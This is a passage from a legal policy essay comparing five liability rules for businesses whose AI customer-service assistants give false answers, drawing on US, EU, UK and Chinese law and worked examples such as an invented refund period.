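3. Fault rule: the deployer pays only if it was careless.
4. Confirmation rule: answers on certain subjects count only after staff or a set procedure has confirmed them.
5. Certification rule: only answers that the deployer marks as certified bind it.

### Statutes that settle only attribution

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper explains that it applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used the system. It rules out the argument Air Canada tried in *Moffatt*, but it does not create a claim, so the shoe customer would still have to prove negligence or another legal wrong. The shop could still argue that she would have made the trip anyway (causation), that nobody could have predicted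 such an answer (foreseeability), or that she or someone else was partly to blame (comparative fault).

A shop cannot argue that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that it had no way of knowing what the model would say. Both arguments rely on much the same facts, so a foreseeability test may allow the barred argument in another form. A court could distinguish the two by asking whether the shop should have foreseen some false answer about returns, rather than the exact answer the model gave.

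Utah acted earlier. Since May 2024, a company accused of breaking one of the state's main consumer laws cannot use the defence that generative AI made the statement. It must also disclose that it is using AI if a consumer clearly asks. Utah's general law on sales practices sets a minimum payment, so a consumer who loses $20 through a violation can recover $2,000. But many of the deceptive practices listed in that law count as violations only if the company acted knowingly or intentionally. A consumer may therefore still have to prove that a shop knew its assistant was inventing a refund rule, which could be hard if nobody had complained about it before.

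European Union law goes further, though it doesn't mention AI. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had told a customer the wrong end date of a period he had paid for. He timed his cancellation by that date and was billed about €18 for extra days. The court held that a false answer to a single customer can be a misleading commercial practice, even if the company made an honest mistake and the customer could have found the right date himself. The dispute was about a regulator's fine, so the ruling did not compensate him. But since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by such practices a remedy, including compensation.

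Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without first going to court. Although a fine does little for an individual customer, it could matter a great deal when an assistant has given the same false answer to thousands of people who would never sue.

In August 2026, the China Consumers Association responded to complaints about companies that refused to honour their AI assistants' answers. Some had told customers that AI answers do not represent the company. According to People's Daily's *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (2026), the association said that an assistant cannot bear liability itself, but that what it tells customers is part of the service the business provides. The association does not apply this to general-purpose chatbots run by someone else, whose answers about a shop generally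 do not bind the shop.

### Bound as if an employee had spoken

Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in an essay on Schneier on Security that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. They point out that a company is already liable for inaccurate summaries by its human writers and bound by contracts that its human agents sign. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI even where it did the job worse, because it would be cheaper and they wouldn't have to pay for its mistakes.

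This argument is persuasive because it depends on what companies would do if only one of the two ways of answering customers carried liability, not on whether a chatbot resembles a person.

The employee rule does not require a company to honour everything its assistant writes, because an employee's promise does not bind the employer if it exceeds the employee's apparent authority or the customer knows it is a mistake. A promise within those limits can still be costly. In one Chinese case, a shop's livestream host promised buyers ten times their money back if a wooden bracelet was not genuine, and a court made the shop pay 10,000 yuan on a sale of 1,000. Under the employee rule, the same promise from the shop's AI assistant would also bind the shop.

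The employee analogy is harder to apply to a false statement that is not a promise. An employer is liable for such a statement if the employee was careless, but a language model cannot be careless in the ordinary sense. A court could instead ask whether a clerk with the same documents would have been careless to give that answer. Saying 90 days when the documents say 30 would nearly always count as careless, so for simple facts the employee rule comes close to strict liability. Applying the rule to AI assistants in England would also require a change in the law on vicarious liability.

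The main objection is that useful assistants would disappear. Schneier and Sanders calculate that if a tenth of Google's AI search summaries contain mistakes, Google produces about 16,000 faulty ones every second, and they recognise that liability on that scale could be devastating for the product. They also expect that some AI lawyers and doctors would not be commercially viable, and say they are "OK with this outcome". That view is reasonable for an AI doctor but less convincing for a bus company's timetable assistant, whose occasional errors do passengers little harm and whose closure would leave them with no answer at night.

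### Paying only for what the person lost

In April 2026 a man surnamed Gong chose a used car on a Beijing dealer's app. The dealer's AI assistant told him the price of 28,700 yuan included transfer and registration fees, and he paid a deposit of 2,000 yuan. A salesperson then asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. Under the employee rule, the dealer would probably have to pay that fee itself. Under the reliance rule, Gong would cancel the purchase and get his deposit back, which is what he asked for when he complained to the consumer association.

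Fuller and Perdue rank reliance above expectation, which supports this rule. Like the 2015 US policy on mistaken air fares, the rule stops people from profiting by hunting for errors. It also suits public bodies, because repaying a loss doesn't override the statute.

But it can make false promises profitable. Suppose the dealer's assistant leaves out the transfer fee in conversations with 100 buyers, and 90 of them pay it anyway because they don't want to start looking again. The dealer collects 90,000 yuan and returns ten deposits. The incentive is weaker for honest mistakes, but a dealer still has little reason to look for errors that it profits from.

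Reliance losses are also often too small to be worth claiming. A minimum payment like Utah's would help, but paying $2,000 for a wasted train fare would bring back the windfall that the rule is supposed to avoid. A minimum closer to the cost of making a claim would create a smaller windfall.

### Paying only for carelessness

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), its opinions on how courts should decide disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the 24 articles are judicial policy, which guides courts nationwide in applying existing law but creates no new law. Under Article 3, a person injured by a civil wrong committed with AI generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault, unless a statute imposes strict liability or presumes fault.

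The article tells judges what to consider:

- the setting in which the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user of the AI could foresee and control the harm.

Defenders of this approach mostly argue that it protects innovation. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, argues that these factors limit each party's duty of care and so keep heavy liability from discouraging new technology. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that without fault there is no liability, so companies need not constantly fear blame. According to Zhao, the court wanted to avoid excessive liability while the industry is at an early stage. That reason is stronger for the developer of a new model than for a shop that buys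 a finished assistant to save on wages, and it will weaken as the industry matures.

The court was concerned with safety as well as protecting the industry. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) reports that the court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, wanted judges to restrain the profit motive of developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety.

Under a fault rule, customers would struggle to prove their case because they cannot see how the shop tested its assistant. The court recognised a similar problem in copyright disputes. According to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence of its training data and of how its model works, because nobody else can obtain it. The same reasoning would justify making a deployer produce its logs and test results. The European Commission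 proposed a similar duty to disclose evidence for AI generally, along with a presumption that helped claimants prove causation, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Article 7 of the opinions adds a notice rule for harm to reputation or privacy. A provider of generative AI becomes liable if it receives a proper complaint and does not promptly stop the output. Si Yanli, a deputy director at the court's research office, defended this rule by saying that providers cannot foresee what users will type or check every result (Lv, 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*). That defence would hardly apply to a shop whose AI assistant answers questions about the shop's own returns policy. Extending the notice rule to false answers would also help few customers, since most discover the mistake only after they have acted on it.

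The court's consumer provisions deal with unfair differences in price set by algorithms and with sellers who use AI to impersonate celebrities, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). They do not cover customer service. Article 3 covers civil wrongs, not broken contracts. Under China's Civil Code, a party that breaks a contract is generally liable even if it was not careless. A careful Chinese shop could therefore owe nothing for its AI assistant's false statement but still have to keep a promise the assistant made.

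In *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (Beijing Daily, 2026), Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at a Beijing court, explained when such a promise exists. An answer from a shop's own assistant that goods damaged in transit qualify for a full refund is specific enough to become part of the contract, but an answer that the shop will "try to coordinate" is not. A court should also look at the product page, the order terms and what the parties said later, and a customer who knew or should have known of an obvious error cannot hold the shop fully responsible. These limits are close to those on a human employee's promise. Chinese law therefore applies a fault rule to false information and something close to the employee rule to promises, so the September opinions do not prove that Chinese companies are liable only for carelessness.

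### Leaving some subjects to staff

China's national standard GB/T 47746-2026, on dividing customer service between people and AI, took effect on 1 September 2026. *AI客服“转人工”难？“新国标”来了* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) reports that the standard lets an assistant answer ordinary questions and describe products on its own, with a clear AI label and a risk warning. On prices, discounts, refunds, compensation and contract changes, the assistant may explain the rules, collect documents and open a case. Final confirmation should then come from staff or a standard procedure.

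In Legal Daily's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施* (2026), Wu Yansong, who helped to draft the standard, singled out four measures: making customer service clearly visible, sending complex problems to staff, transferring customers' details so that they do not have to repeat themselves, and offering several easy ways to switch to a person. Reserving prices and refunds was not among them. Wu also said that companies should treat their assistants' answers as commitments, but he offered this as advice and did not attribute it to a clause in the standard. The standard is therefore weak authority for the claim that Chinese companies cannot disown what their AI promises, and contract law, as Li explained it, supports that claim much better.

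The standard is recommended, not compulsory, so a company faces no penalty just for ignoring it. But Wu and Liao Huaixue, a lawyer interviewed by People's Daily Overseas Edition, both expect regulators and courts to use it as a reference. Regulators and courts could then use the confirmation rule to judge fault, and a shop that let its assistant approve refunds alone might look careless.

Confirmation can prevent a loss, rather than leaving the parties to argue about it afterwards. If staff had checked the 90-day answer before the shoe customer took the train, she would have stayed at home. The rule also focuses staff on subjects where errors cost money.

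The confirmation rule works only if customers can reach the staff. One shopper in Xuzhou spent more than an hour trying to return a purchase through a platform's assistant before a person telephoned her and settled the matter in a few sentences. Some academics suspect that companies deliberately make it hard to reach a person so that customers give up on their complaints. Such a company could use the rule to avoid being bound by anything its assistant said about money, because no staff would be available to confirm it.

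A fixed list of subjects is also a crude guide to risk. Refunds are on the list, yet a returns period is among the easiest things for an assistant to state correctly. Li Ning, a management professor at Tsinghua University, suggests dividing the work by whether an error can be reversed and how large the loss would be. That seems a better test, though a deployer would have to apply it topic by topic. Disputes are most likely when an assistant gives a firm answer about a refund without sending the customer for confirmation, and the reported rule does not cover who pays in that case.

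### Binding only the answers marked as certified

The certification rule would structure an assistant's binding answers like advance rulings. The deployer would choose the topics on which the assistant's answers bind it. On those topics, the assistant would ask for the necessary facts, state its answer, and issue a reference number with a saved record of the facts and the answer. Everything else the assistant said would be general information.

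Both sides would know their legal position before anyone spent money, and the deployer could estimate in advance what its mistakes would cost. If a statute backed the certificates, this would also be the only rule here that entitled the benefit claimant to her extra four weeks.

However, the deployer decides what to certify. A shop could certify its opening hours, leave its refund rules uncertified, and still advertise that it offers binding answers. Customers would have to notice the difference, and the research on warnings gives little reason to think they would. Someone asking a quick question about shoes is not looking for a reference number. The rule suits people who know they are making a large decision, such as taxpayers or importers, better than it suits ordinary shoppers.

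### Five statements under the five rules

The table applies each rule to five false statements. The first comes from the shoe case, except that here the customer asked before buying the shoes and would have bought them anyway. The second concerns the Chevrolet for a dollar, and the third concerns the benefit claimant's eight weeks abroad. In the fourth, a clinic's assistant wrongly calls a doctor a specialist. The patient pays €900 for treatment that would be worth €1,000 from a specialist but is worth €600 from this doctor. In the fifth, the shop's assistant says that worn shoes can "usually" be returned within 90 days, but the shop never accepts them after 30. The confirmation column assumes that the assistant told the person to get confirmation and that she did not.

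| Statement | Employee rule | Reliance rule | Fault rule | Confirmation rule | Certification rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented refund right | Shop pays £95 | Shop pays £17 | Shop pays £17 if careless | Customer bears the loss | Shop pays £95 if certified |
| One-dollar sale | No sale | Nothing to pay | Nothing to pay | No sale | No sale |
| Forbidden benefit | Claimant loses £360 | Department pays £360 if legislation allows | The same, but only if careless | Claimant loses £360 | Department pays £360 if certified under a statute |
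| False professional title | Clinic pays €400 | Clinic pays €300 | Clinic pays €300 if careless | Not a reserved subject | Clinic pays €400 if certified |
| Hedged answer | Shop pays £17 at most | Shop pays £17, or less if she should have checked | The same, but only if careless | Customer bears the loss | Customer bears the loss |

None of the rules binds an organisation to a statement that a user obtained by manipulating its assistant, so the one-dollar car is no reason to prefer one rule over another. A certificate should also fail if the user manipulated the assistant, just as a tax ruling fails if the applicant misdescribed the facts.

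The rules differ most when a statute forbids the benefit. Under the employee rule, the claimant recovers nothing for the payments she missed, because a human official could not have bound the department either. Confirmation by staff might have helped her, but only if they had told her the right limit. If they had repeated the mistake, the statute would still have barred the payments.

The false title shows a different gap in the Chinese list of reserved subjects, which omits professional qualifications. A patient may care about these far more than about a discount, and they are easy to certify because they rarely change and the clinic has the documents. In Germany, a consumer association could have the statement stopped whichever rule governed compensation, as the ruling in Hamm shows.

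The employee rule is hardest to apply to hedged answers. If a clerk said "usually", no reasonable customer would take that as a promise, so the customer could not demand the refund. But "usually" was false, because the shop never takes back worn shoes after 30 days. If the clerk was careless, the employer might owe the customer the £17. Treating every hedged answer as harmless would overlook this liability and reward the vague wording that the incentive model predicts.

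Deployers would adapt their assistants to whichever rule applied. For a question about returning worn shoes, the likely results are these.

| Rule | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Employee rule | "30 days" if the shop has tested the topic, and a transfer to staff or a "usually" if it has not |
| Reliance rule | "30 days", with advice to call before travelling |
| Fault rule | Whatever the model produces, above a standard warning |
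| Confirmation rule | An explanation of the policy, then "our staff will confirm your refund" |
| Certification rule | A reference number on a few topics and free conversation on the rest |

The reliance rule gives the shop a reason to help customers check an answer before they spend money, because it pays less if they do. The fault rule encourages honesty only up to a point. Once the shop has done what a court would call reasonable, it gains nothing by making its assistant's confidence more accurate. Certification could worsen overconfidence outside the certified topics, where the shop could let its assistant sound as sure as it liked without risking liability. Keeping at least the fault rule for uncertified answers would reduce that danger.

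### Is existing law enough?

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would probably advise against enacting any of these as a special rule for AI. He argues that fraud, contract and negligence law already cover the harms that new technology causes, and that lawmakers have overreacted to inventions since the printing press. Lawmakers cannot predict how a fast-moving technology will develop, so they write rules for problems that may soon change. Large companies have the money and the motive to shape those rules in their favour, and agencies find existing rules hard to update.

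Some of this applies well to chatbots. Courts in Canada and Germany readily treated a chatbot's words as the company's own under law that does not mention AI. The Chinese standard's list of reserved subjects could become outdated. If assistants become more accurate about refunds than tired staff, compulsory confirmation will add delay and mistakes. Certification carries the risk of capture that Dickinson describes, because a large airline could afford a demanding test for certified answers that a small competitor could not.

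He would prefer the courts to develop the law gradually, but disputes over a few hundred pounds rarely become court cases. Even capable judges may therefore lack the cases they need to develop the law. A cheap tribunal like British Columbia's might provide a better test of whether existing law is enough than more articles defending that view.

The benefit claimant needs a legislature in any case, because courts will not override the statute.

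Dickinson accepts some change, but thinks it should be "rare, modest, and general". AB 316 comes fairly close to that standard. It removes one bad excuse, leaves the ordinary defences in place and does not prescribe how an assistant must work. It could have been more general by making businesses answerable for statements from any automated system, which would have covered scripted chatbots without argument over whether they were AI.

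### Small businesses and models they cannot inspect

A shoe shop with three employees did not train the model behind its assistant and cannot find out why the assistant wrote 90 instead of 30. Making the shop pay can look like punishing it for someone else's product.

Larger companies also tend to save more by using AI assistants. People's Daily Overseas Edition reports that an AI customer-service system in China costs tens of thousands of yuan a year, while a single human agent earns 5,000 yuan a month or more. Suppose the system costs 40,000 yuan a year and each agent earns 5,000 yuan a month. After paying for the system, a company that replaces ten agents saves 560,000 yuan a year, enough to honour 1,400 mistakes of 400 yuan each. A shop that replaces one agent saves 20,000 yuan, enough for 50. If the assistant repeats the same error to 200 customers, honouring it costs 80,000 yuan, which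 is a seventh of the larger company's annual savings but four years of the shop's.

This is a serious argument for limiting what a small deployer pays, but a poor one for leaving the loss with the customer, who cannot inspect the model either and did not choose it. The shop can choose the vendor, keep its own pages correct, restrict the assistant to a few topics and test it with many wordings of the same question before customers use it. A shop that cannot do this could publish its returns policy on a page instead of using an assistant.

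The Supreme People's Court offers a principle for dividing the cost between the shop and the vendor. For copyright infringement by AI, it wants each party's responsibility to match its control and its duty of care. More generally, the court tells judges in its opinions to consider how much control different kinds of model allow when they divide liability among developers, providers and users. On that principle, the shop and the vendor would each pay for their own errors, but the customer should not have to work out whose error misled her. She could claim from the shop, which could then claim from the vendor. California law broadly permits this, since defendants who share the blame are generally each liable for the claimant's whole financial loss and can settle the shares between themselves.

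In practice the shop may recover little, because it accepted the vendor's standard terms, which may cap or exclude the claim, and it has no bargaining power to change them. In Britain a court can strike out such a term between businesses if it is unreasonable, but a small shop is unlikely to sue a software company over a few refunds. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it will not help a shop that has had to honour a false refund rule.

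Free models make recovery harder still. The Chinese court's opinions allow judges to excuse a developer that gives away open-source code and has disclosed its functions and safety risks. 央视新闻 quotes Shen as explaining that such a developer earns nothing and cannot control what others build. That is fair to the developer, but a shop that builds its assistant on free software to save the vendor's fee may have to bear the full cost of a wrong answer.
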